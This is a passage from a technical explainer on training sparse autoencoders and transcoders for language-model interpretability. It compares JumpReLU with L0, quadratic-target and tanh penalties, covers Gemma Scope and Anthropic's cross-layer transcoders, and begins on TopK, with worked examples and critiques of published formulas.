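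$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (y_n - \hat{y}_n) - \lambda\Big)\, K\!\left(\frac{z_{i,n} - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This has the form of a kernel estimate of the expected loss's gradient, except that it uses the full error y − ŷ where the derivation used r. The difference averages out if equally many tokens fall just below and just above the threshold. Just below it, the feature is off, so the error equals r. Just above it, the feature is on, so the error is about r − θ_i d_i. Over both groups, 2θ_i d_i · (y − ŷ) then averages to 2θ_i d_i · r − θ_i²‖d_i‖², which is G_i. With the exact encoder of the two-token example, tokens just below the threshold contribute 2θ² and tokens just above contribute 0, for an average of θ².

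### Choosing the bandwidth

A narrow window gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a feature has a positive pre-activation on 1% of tokens, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so that its density in that range is 0.05. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.001, only about one batch in five has a value in the window. The estimated density is about five times too high in that batch and zero in the other four. The estimate is still right on average, and the threshold moves so little at each step that the noise can average out. With ε a hundred times smaller, only about one batch in 500 has a value in the window, and the estimate in that batch is about 500 times too high.

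A wide window makes the estimate steadier but biased. With ε = 0.1, the same feature would have about 20 values in the window per batch, but the window would cover half of the feature's range, so many of those values would be too far from the threshold to show what happens at it. For an exact encoder with values spread evenly across the window, the estimated gain is θ² − θε/4 instead of θ². With λ = 1 and ε = 1, the threshold then settles at 1.13 instead of 1, so the network drops some features that it should have kept. With other distributions, the bias can be larger, smaller or even reversed.

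Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saw both failures in *Gemma Scope* when they tried different bandwidths on SAEs. A large ε produced SAEs with good sparsity but worse reconstruction than necessary. A small ε made the gradients so noisy that the thresholds failed to train, and the SAEs didn't become sparse. They settled on ε = 0.001 for every layer. This value only makes sense because they first scale the language model's activations so that the mean squared length of the vectors is 1. The unscaled lengths can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so a window that was narrow for one layer would be wide for another.

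### Training everything else

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the substitute gradients only for the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do with TopK. This removes the shrinkage that L1 causes. The argument about the encoder's bias that gave λ/2 for L1 now gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,d_i \cdot (y - \hat{y}) \;\middle|\; a_i > 0\,\right] = 0$$

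so the encoder has no systematic reason to underestimate active features.

However, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so it doesn't train the encoder to use fewer features. In the LessWrong discussion *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers said they had tried adding substitute gradients for the other parameters, but this worked less well than training only the thresholds. They had also tried replacing the L0 penalty with L1, which gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Anthropic's tanh penalty does train the encoder to use fewer features.

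The evidence that the method works comes mainly from SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three places within each layer, one of them the MLP output. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs increased the model's loss less than Gated SAEs did, and they were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. They had few dead features, even without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which fits the size of the differences. The MLP-output results are the closest to transcoders, although the SAE's task is easier.

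Others have found the method hard to use. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner describes training runs that needed about two billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and increasing λ seemed to have no effect, so the training looked broken. The practitioner never got the method to work on a toy model.

The slow start may partly come from how slowly the thresholds move. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start them at 0.001 and train the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. The Adam optimiser moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. A threshold therefore needs about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens, to rise a hundredfold if every step raises it, and longer if the gradients are noisy.

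### Why λ doesn't fix L0

In the two-token example, four features stay active for any λ between 0.49 and 2.25, five for λ = 0.4, and three for λ = 3. We can calculate these counts in advance only because the example gives the ideal magnitudes. In real training, the magnitudes depend on the directions the network learns, and λ influences those directions only indirectly, through the thresholds.

The need to search for a suitable λ also makes it harder to compare SAEs at the same sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this search a major drawback of the JumpReLU penalty. They note that Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluated the SAEs whose L0 was closest to their target, so some of the SAEs compared directly had clearly different sparsity levels.

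A value of λ may not even carry over from one implementation to another. The pseudocode that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published applies the penalty to the values after JumpReLU, not to the pre-activations. JumpReLU has already set values just below the threshold to zero, which usually puts them outside the window. Taken literally, the code therefore lets only tokens just above the threshold contribute to the penalty's gradient, which makes the penalty about half as strong as in the formula. This does no harm to anyone who tries a range of λ anyway.

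### Penalising the distance from a target

Since the STE can handle other functions of the count, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty with a target L0*:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^*} - 1\right)^2$$

SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 1 and several target L0s ended up with L0s close to those targets. Their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that of SAEs trained with the linear penalty.

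For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the scaling:

$$S = \lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^*}\, (L_0 - L_0^*)^2$$

The slope of this penalty is the extra cost of one more active feature:

$$\frac{dS}{dL_0} = \frac{4\lambda\,(L_0 - L_0^*)}{L_0^*}$$

The slope depends only on λ and the proportional distance between L0 and its target, so the same λ can work for a target of 10 or 150. In the earlier version, the slope at a given proportional distance shrinks as the target grows.

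| L0 as a multiple of the target | Slope of the quadratic penalty | Slope of the linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | λ |
| 1.1 | 0.4λ | λ |
| 1.25 | λ | λ |
| 1.5 | 2λ | λ |
| 2.0 | 4λ | λ |

McDougall and colleagues say that the factor 2/L0* makes the penalty's gradient roughly match the linear penalty's when L0 is about twice the target. But at twice the target, the slope of their formula is 4λ, four times that of the linear penalty, and the two slopes match at 1.25 times the target. A factor of 1/(2L0*) would give the match they describe, so the 2 may be in the wrong place in the printed formula.

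With either factor the slope is zero at the target, and this is why training tends to overshoot. At the target one more active feature costs nothing, but it usually still improves the reconstruction, so the thresholds fall and L0 rises. It stops rising when the slope equals g, the reduction in error from one more feature:

$$\frac{4\lambda\,(L_0 - L_0^*)}{L_0^*} = g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_0 = L_0^*\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right)$$

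If g is 0.4λ at that point, L0 ends up 10% above the target. A larger λ reduces the overshoot but can't remove it as long as extra features help. Zhuo and colleagues found that L0 settled well above its target on Qwen3-8B, which is the direction this formula predicts.

### Per token or per batch?

The linear penalty gives the same result whether the code counts features on each token and averages the penalties, or averages the counts first. The quadratic penalty does not. If the code applies it to each token separately, its average is

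$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L_0 - L_0^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[L_0] - L_0^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(L_0)$$

The variance term pushes every token towards the same number of features, much as TopK does. If the code first averages L0 over the batch, only the first term remains, and complex tokens can use more features than simple ones.

In the two-token example, penalizing the batch's average L0 keeps a different set of features from penalizing each token's L0. With McDougall and colleagues' formula, a target of 2 and λ = 0.5, both versions keep five active features, for an average L0 of 2.5. Four of these are the ones the linear penalty kept at λ = 1. The batch-average version adds feature 4 on token B, which has the largest ideal magnitude of those left (0.7), and its total error is 0.50. The per-token version adds feature 2 on token A (0.6) instead, because token B is already above its target with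 three features while token A has only one. Its total error is 0.63.

McDougall and colleagues write the penalty in terms of the number of features active on a single token, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done. But they introduce it as a way to reach a specific expected sparsity, which suggests an average across tokens. It is unclear from their description whether they penalized the per-token number or the average. The choice matters because a main reason to prefer JumpReLU over TopK, which Lieberum and colleagues mention, is that the number of active features can vary between tokens.

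### Features that fire too often

An L0 penalty controls how many features are active per token on average, but not how evenly that activity is spread across features. Average L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies, meaning the share of tokens on which each feature is active. One feature that fires on half of all tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on one token in a thousand.

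Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These features tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 in an SAE with 131,000 features. They still matter when interpreting the features active on a single token, because 80 features that each fire on 10% of tokens would account for eight of the active features on an average token.

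Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency. If f_i is feature i's frequency in a batch, the penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where f_0 sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With f_0 at 10%, a feature that fires on one token in a thousand costs 1% more than under the plain L0 penalty. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens costs twice as much, and one that fires on half of them costs six times as much. The STE makes this possible, because a feature's frequency is just its contribution to L0 averaged over the batch.

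On SAEs for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely removed the high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution about the same. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing these features was an improvement, because the penalty might only split one frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and some frequent features might represent something real.

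Some evidence supports the second possibility. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on SAEs, reports that most of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. We would expect such pairs if the model tracks a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a single feature can't take negative values. Changing the SAE's random seed changed the individual features, but the subspace they covered stayed much the same. If these features do reflect part of the model's computation, a penalty that removes them may force the network to represent that part less directly.

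McDougall and colleagues nevertheless included a penalty of this kind in Gemma Scope 2. They kept the quadratic L0 penalty as the main one and added a second penalty on high-frequency features, which they describe only in words. They report that an aggressive version eliminated all features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, but they show this only for SAEs on the residual stream, not for transcoders.

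### The two releases

The first Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. It also includes one set of transcoders, which covers the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues used the linear penalty and obtained different L0s by trying different values of λ. Training the whole collection took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, so a way to choose L0 in advance would be attractive.

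Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and transcoders have a much larger place in it:

| Type | Gemma 3 models | Layers | Features | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | All five sizes | Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoder | All five sizes | Four selected layers | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| CLT | 270M and 1B | All layers together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

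McDougall and colleagues trained these transcoders with and without a skip connection, a matrix that maps the layer's input straight to its output. The connection handles the linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour, so the features don't have to model it.

Gemma Scope 2 keeps most of the first release's training settings, including ε = 0.001, initial thresholds of 0.001, a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 4,096 tokens. One change is a longer warm-up for the penalty. λ still rises linearly from zero to its full value, but over 50,000 steps (about 205 million tokens) instead of 10,000 (about 41 million). This gives the network more time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength.

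Training a CLT from scratch would take a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues assembled each one from single-layer models they had already trained. Simply joining these models produced many duplicate features, because different layers often have features for the same concept. They therefore worked through the layers from earliest to latest, and each time they chose a feature, they ruled out the most similar feature in each later layer. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.

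The combined model starts with far more active features than the final CLT should have. To keep training stable, McDougall and colleagues started with a high target L0, based on the sum of the single-layer L0s, and lowered it to the final value over 50,000 steps. This suggests that the CLT targets of 50 and 150 are also sums over layers. For the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, a total of 150 would mean about six active features per layer.

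### What the evaluations cover

Most of the evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 are of SAEs. McDougall and colleagues report firing frequencies and automated interpretability scores only for SAEs. They also initialize a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations at several layers, from single-layer models and check how far its features move from their starting values. They do not do this for a CLT.

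Gemma Scope 2 reports two results for transcoders and CLTs. First, a skip connection lowers the FVU of both at the same L0. Second, in attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B, the CLT needed fewer features than the per-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output, and skip connections helped both. This agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues found about CLTs, but the published graph comparison covers only one prompt, which begins an acronym ("The National Data Authority (N"). Neither result compares the L0 penalty with another sparsity mechanism.

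It isn't clear whether McDougall and colleagues trained the transcoders with an L0 penalty. In the main text, they describe the quadratic penalty as the method for the whole release. In an appendix, however, they say they typically trained transcoders and multi-layer models with BatchTopK, which runs faster on Google's chips, and then converted them to JumpReLU by choosing a threshold for each feature. In the same appendix, they also describe BatchTopK as an experiment and say the final release contains only JumpReLU SAEs. The falling target doesn't show which account is right, because one can lower BatchTopK's k during training as easily as L0*. The activation function in the released models doesn't either, because a converted BatchTopK transcoder also uses JumpReLU.

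## JumpReLU with a tanh penalty: Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders

The L0 penalty trains the thresholds but gives the encoder no reason to use fewer features. Anthropic's CLTs also use JumpReLU, but they replace the count with a smooth function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Ameisen and colleagues minimise the sum of two losses. One is the squared error, added up over the layers:

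$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|_2^2$$

The other is the sparsity penalty, added up over the layers and over the N features in each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and approaches 1 when the input is large. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and W_dec,i stands for these vectors joined end to end. Multiplying the length of W_dec,i by the feature's activation gives the size of the feature's whole contribution, which we can call its scaled activation s. As with L1, including the length stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors.

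If we join the outputs of all the layers end to end in the same way, a CLT becomes an ordinary transcoder that writes to one long vector. The two-token example therefore still applies if the joined decoder vectors have length 1.

### Between L1 and L0

The slope of the penalty with respect to s is

$$\lambda c \left(1 - \tanh^2(cs)\right)$$

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, published the Anthropic team's training recipe two months before the CLT paper, and they set c to 4. With λ = 1, this gives:

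| Scaled activation s | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.000002 |

Compared with an L1 penalty with the same λ, the tanh penalty has four times the slope for a feature that is barely active and almost no slope at a scaled activation of 1. Above about 0.5, every feature gets nearly the same penalty, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of such features. The constant c determines whether the penalty behaves more like L1 or L0. If c is very small, tanh stays in its linear range, which gives an L1 penalty with coefficient λc. A very large c gives any positive activation a penalty of λ, as L0 does.

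In the two-token example with λ = 1, minimizing the loss keeps the same four features as the L0 penalty did. Shrinkage reduces even the weakest of them, feature 3 on token B, by less than 0.0001, so the total error is again 0.99.

### Why a silent feature stays silent

Gradient descent may not find that minimum. For one feature with ideal magnitude m, the loss is

$$(m - a)^2 + \lambda \tanh(ca)$$

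and its slope at a = 0 is −2m + λc. If m is below λc/2, which is 2 here, the slope is positive, so a small increase in a makes the loss worse. Zero is then a local minimum.

Feature 3 on token B has an ideal magnitude of 1.5. Leaving it off gives a loss of 2.25, all from error, while keeping it at 1.5 gives a loss of 1.00, all from the penalty. But as the feature's value increases from zero, the loss rises to about 2.36 at 0.16 before it falls. Gradient descent therefore pushes the feature back to zero from any value below 0.16 and up to 1.5 from any value above it. If the feature stays off, the total error is 3.24 instead of 0.99, which is worse than the 2.95 that the L1 penalty gave. An L1 penalty can't cause this problem because, with it, the loss has only one minimum for each feature.

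The same thing happens in reverse. Feature 4 on token B has an ideal magnitude of 0.7, so leaving it off would cost only 0.49. If it is already active, though, it sits on the flat part of the curve, where the penalty pushes too weakly to remove it. Which features are active thus depends on their history as well as on λ:

| λ | An active feature stays on if m is above | Keeping it lowers the loss if m is above | A silent feature turns on if m is above |
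|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 4.5 | 40 |

For λ below about 0.16, there is only one minimum and the three cut-offs coincide. They move apart as λ grows. In the two-token example, starting with every feature at zero and λ = 1 leaves three features active. Raising λ slowly from 0 to 1 leaves five active, with feature 4 on token B at 0.66 and a total error of 0.50. The solution with the lowest loss has four active features.

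A real transcoder is less rigid than this. A feature uses the same encoder weights on every token, so updates from tokens where it is active can activate it on others. Noise between batches can push a value over a small barrier. Training can also raise a feature's threshold, which removes weak activations that the penalty's slope alone would leave in place. The main risk of this penalty is dead features, which are inactive on every token. None of these effects help them, because their encoders receive no gradient from the reconstruction error.

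### The January 2025 recipe

Conerly and colleagues wrote their recipe for SAEs and crosscoders, but its formulas allow the target to differ from the input, as in a transcoder. They present it as informal notes and say that they haven't tested each choice separately. Several settings differ sharply from those of the first Gemma Scope:

| Setting | L0 recipe (Gemma Scope) | tanh recipe |
|---|---|---|
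| Scaling of the input | Mean squared length 1 | Mean length √n, for n dimensions |
| Bandwidth ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Rise of λ | First 10,000 steps | Whole run |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The scaling is meant to give λ the same effect for models of different sizes. Conerly and colleagues say they use values around 10, but later in the text they call 20 a reasonable default. λ rises linearly from zero until the last step.

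They don't explain this slow rise, but the table of cut-offs suggests a reason. For a model with 2,048 dimensions, the scaled input vectors have an average length of about 45. At λ = 20, a silent feature in an SAE would need an ideal magnitude of more than 40 to turn back on, which is nearly the length of the vector it helps to reconstruct. Most features would have little chance to develop if training started at λ = 20. With a linear rise, λ reaches 1 only after 5% of training, so the network can form useful features before the penalty is strong enough to keep silent ones at zero.

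The initial biases serve the same purpose. Conerly and colleagues use a sample of the data to set each feature's encoder bias so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the tokens, where m is the number of features. In a dictionary of a million features, each starts active on 1% of tokens. About 10,000 features are then active on each token, and training reduces this number as λ rises. They consider this initialisation important for avoiding dead features.

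One drawback of the schedule is that L0 keeps changing until the end, so a researcher can't judge the final sparsity from a half-finished run. The learning rate also falls linearly to zero over the last fifth of training, while λ makes the last fifth of its rise, so the network becomes less able to adjust as the penalty approaches its maximum. The final L0 therefore depends on both schedules.

A bandwidth of 2 is about 4% of the length of the input vectors for a 2,048-dimensional model, compared with 0.1% in Gemma Scope. The STE's window around the initial threshold of 0.1 runs from −0.9 to 1.1. A window this wide makes the estimate of the threshold's gradient steady but biased.

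That may be part of why the recipe is easier to use. The practitioner who needed about two billion tokens with the L0 penalty found that the tanh version behaved much like L1: changing λ changed L0, training didn't need a huge number of tokens, and the method worked on toy models. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for the SAELens library, also calls the tanh version a bit easier to train, though with more settings to choose. It recommends at least two billion tokens for the L0 version, and a larger bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall.

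### Which gradients reach the encoder

Conerly and colleagues say that, unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, they let the gradient flow through the STE to all the model's parameters, not just the thresholds. Their formulas are hard to square with this. They give the derivative of JumpReLU with respect to the pre-activation as

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

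This is the ordinary derivative, without any substitute. Only the derivative with respect to the threshold uses the window, as in the L0 recipe.

The formulas may be correct and the sentence loosely worded, meaning only that the sparsity penalty now trains all the parameters. The tanh penalty depends on the feature's value, so its gradient passes through JumpReLU to the encoder of every active feature and, through the length term, to the decoder. An L0 penalty provides neither gradient.

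Alternatively, the printed derivative may lack a term. Replacing the jump with a ramp of width ε also changes the derivative with respect to z, adding θ/ε inside the window. A gradient would then reach the encoder weights of inactive features close to their thresholds. At the initial settings θ/ε is 0.1/2 = 0.05, so such a feature would receive a twentieth of the gradient an active one gets, and this fraction would grow as its threshold rose.

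Ameisen and colleagues mention that the STE has nonzero gradients on inactive features, but this fits both readings, because an inactive feature's threshold receives a gradient in either case. The settings in Decode Research's manual (c = 4, ε = 2 and an initial threshold of 0.1) also fit both, so anyone reimplementing the recipe has to choose one reading.

Conerly and colleagues train the logarithm, t, of the threshold θ, and make a smaller error in its gradient. They print the substitute derivative with respect to t as −exp(t)/ε, but this is the derivative with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to t has another factor of θ. The missing factor probably matters little, because the Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size.

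### The pre-activation loss

To revive dead features, Conerly and colleagues add a small penalty on features that don't fire, which they call the pre-act loss and describe as extremely helpful. They print it as

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - a_i\big)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

with λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶. As printed, it can't do what they describe. A silent feature has a_i = 0, so its term is λ_P θ_i‖d_i‖ whether its pre-activation is just below the threshold or far below. The encoder therefore gets no signal. Training could lower the threshold, but a threshold stored as a logarithm always stays above zero, and a feature whose pre-activation is negative on every token would remain dead.

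Using the pre-activation z_i in place of a_i solves the problem:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - z_i\big)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

With a threshold of 0.1 and a pre-activation of −3, the term is now 3.1λ_P‖d_i‖, and it shrinks as the encoder's bias rises. This version also fits the name of the loss and the feature list of Goreg12345's *Crosslayer Transcoder*, a public repository of CLT training code. According to that list, the loss reduces dead features in both ReLU and JumpReLU CLTs. The formula as Conerly and colleagues print it would always be zero in a ReLU CLT, because ReLU has a threshold of zero and never outputs a negative value.

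The coefficient can be tiny because the loss acts on every token where a feature is inactive, which is almost all of them. Conerly and colleagues advise scaling it down relative to the other coefficients by about the fraction of tokens on which a typical feature fires. The loss can still move a dead feature's parameters, because Adam's rescaling produces steps of roughly the learning rate even when all the gradients are small, provided they point the same way. For an active feature, the much larger gradients from the reconstruction error outweigh those from the pre-activation loss.

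A revived feature may not stay active. When it first crosses a threshold of 0.1, its activation is on the steep part of the tanh curve. In the example with λ = 1, the feature with an ideal magnitude of 1.5 would return at 0.1, below the barrier at 0.16, and become inactive again. A threshold above 0.16 would help here, since the feature would return above the barrier.

### The CLTs that Anthropic trained

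Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Counted over all layers, the CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the small model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest runs used about 3 billion tokens for the small model and about 16 billion for Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave readable attribution graphs. Their largest CLTs had L0s of 88 on the small model and 235 on Haiku. The team describes the whole replacement model as having around a hundred active features at each token position, so these L0s appear to be sums over layers. The small model has 17 MLP layers, so 88 would mean about five active features per layer.

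When Ameisen and colleagues kept λ constant on the small model as the dictionary grew, L0 stayed roughly the same. On Haiku, L0 rose with the number of features unless they also raised λ. The tanh penalty therefore shares the L0 penalty's main practical weakness, which is that researchers have to find λ by trial. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU, so trying five values of λ would take around 19,000 hours.

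In a demanding test, Anthropic replaced all the MLP layers with the CLT's reconstructions at once and ran the model without correcting the errors. The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions wouldn't inflate the results. With the largest CLT, the small model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. CLTs matched the original more often than PLTs, and larger CLTs more often than smaller ones.

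These results don't isolate the effect of the tanh penalty. The PLT comparison changes the architecture, and the size comparison changes the number of features and the length of training. Ameisen and colleagues report that JumpReLU with tanh modestly outperformed alternatives on reconstruction error at a given L0, but they don't name the alternatives or give numbers. They suspect that other combinations could do about as well.

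### An open-source version

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a public library for training CLTs that follows Anthropic's recommendations for initialisation and training. Its main example is a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

Training of this kind starts dense and becomes sparse. In their run, L0 had fallen below 100 a third of the way through and kept falling. Most of a CLT's computation is in its decoder, and code that looks up only the active features can skip most of that computation once few features are active. Draye and colleagues found that with 32 times as many features per layer as the model has dimensions, the lookup becomes faster than multiplying by the whole matrix once fewer than about 100 features are active. With 8 times as many, the threshold is about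 20. Their library starts with the full multiplication and switches to the lookup during training. A fixed small k would allow the lookup from the first step.

Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. They give only these approximate figures for both models together, without each CLT's L0, so a fair comparison with Anthropic's CLTs isn't possible.

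It's unclear whether the CLTs from LLM-Interp's *CLT-Forge* library used a tanh penalty. The README describes them as "L1-regularized JumpReLU CLTs" but also says that they follow Anthropic's guidelines. "L1-regularized" may be loose wording for a penalty on feature values, or the code may use real L1. The difference is large, since L1 penalizes a feature with a scaled activation of 5 five times as much as one with a scaled activation of 1, while tanh penalizes it only about 1.3 times as much.

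### Does the penalty favour the wrong circuits?

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT can reconstruct a model's activations through different steps than the model uses. In a post on the forum LessWrong about a one-week project, a group of researchers argues that the training loss encourages this.

Suppose a model computes B from A in an early layer, then computes C from B in a later one. A faithful CLT needs one feature that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. But a CLT feature can write to any later layer, so the first feature could write both B and C. If the reconstruction is equally good, this version has a lower loss because fewer features are active. The traced circuit then goes directly from A to C, and B appears to play no part in producing C.

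The group built a small network to test this. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways the two XORs can be true, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results. The group then trained a JumpReLU CLT on all 16 possible inputs. When the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false. PLTs trained on the same network did recover the second step, because a second-layer PLT has to produce that layer's output from that layer's input.

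The example proves that a CLT can have no reconstruction error and still describe the wrong computation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, but the number of entries grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the group concede that CLTs may have fewer opportunities for such shortcuts in real models. One commenter suggested running the network on inputs other than the 16 it was built for, where a lookup table and the real circuit should give different answers.

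To get evidence from a real model, the group trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which the group also trained jointly, the number of active features was similar across layers. This fits the group's argument, but it would also happen if the CLT were correctly merging features that the model repeats from layer to layer, as CLTs are meant to do.

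Their most specific case is a sentence from the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In PLTs, the group found late-layer features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and in an invented licence it shifted the predictions towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The group found no counterpart in a CLT for the same model, where the circuit ran mostly from features in the first two layers and looked like pure memorisation. The late-layer features probably reflect something the model computes, since suppressing them changes its output in the expected way. But the CLT and the PLTs came from different research teams, so differences in training could also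 explain why the group found no counterpart. The group acknowledge that the CLT's account might be the right one.

Ameisen and colleagues' own tests point to a smaller difference. They changed a feature's value in both the original model and the version built from the CLT, holding attention fixed, and compared how later layers responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and agreement fell in further layers. PLTs gave broadly similar results. If CLTs often skipped steps that PLTs captured, PLTs should have done clearly better, although an average over many changes could hide failures on particular circuits.

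The group trace part of the problem to the length term in the penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, not 4. They propose adding the four lengths instead, so that writing to four layers would be penalized as much as four separate features. They hadn't trained a CLT this way, but Hansen, who has released CLTs for the Qwen3 models, replied that he had tried it a little. He found that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, and that it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made c harder to choose.

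The shape of tanh can explain why so little changed. For a feature with an activation of 1, the costs in units of λ are:

| Penalty | One feature writing to four layers, joined length | The same feature, summed lengths | Four features, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weighted by length | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| tanh with c = 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The group's reasoning holds for L1, where summing the lengths removes the advantage a feature gets from writing to several layers. With tanh, a feature of this size is already on the flat part of the curve, so doubling the length inside the function barely raises the penalty. The advantage comes from counting features regardless of how many layers they write to, so it remains in full with an L0 penalty or a fixed k.

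Applying tanh to each layer's contribution separately and adding the results would raise the penalty on the cross-layer feature to 4.00, but it would also remove much of the incentive to merge features that do persist across layers. Neither Hansen nor the group reports trying this. The group also proposes letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and rule out the longest shortcuts, though a feature could still skip a step within its five layers.

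## TopK: skip transcoders on Pythia, Llama and Gemma

With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, so there is no λ to search for. Let S be the set of the k features with the largest pre-activations on a token. Then

$$a_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the training loss is simply the squared error. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced this rule for small networks trained on images of digits and toys. Gao and colleagues applied it to SAEs for language models, and Paulo and colleagues then used it for transcoders.

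The gradient passes only through the features that TopK keeps:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} -2\, d_i \cdot (y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

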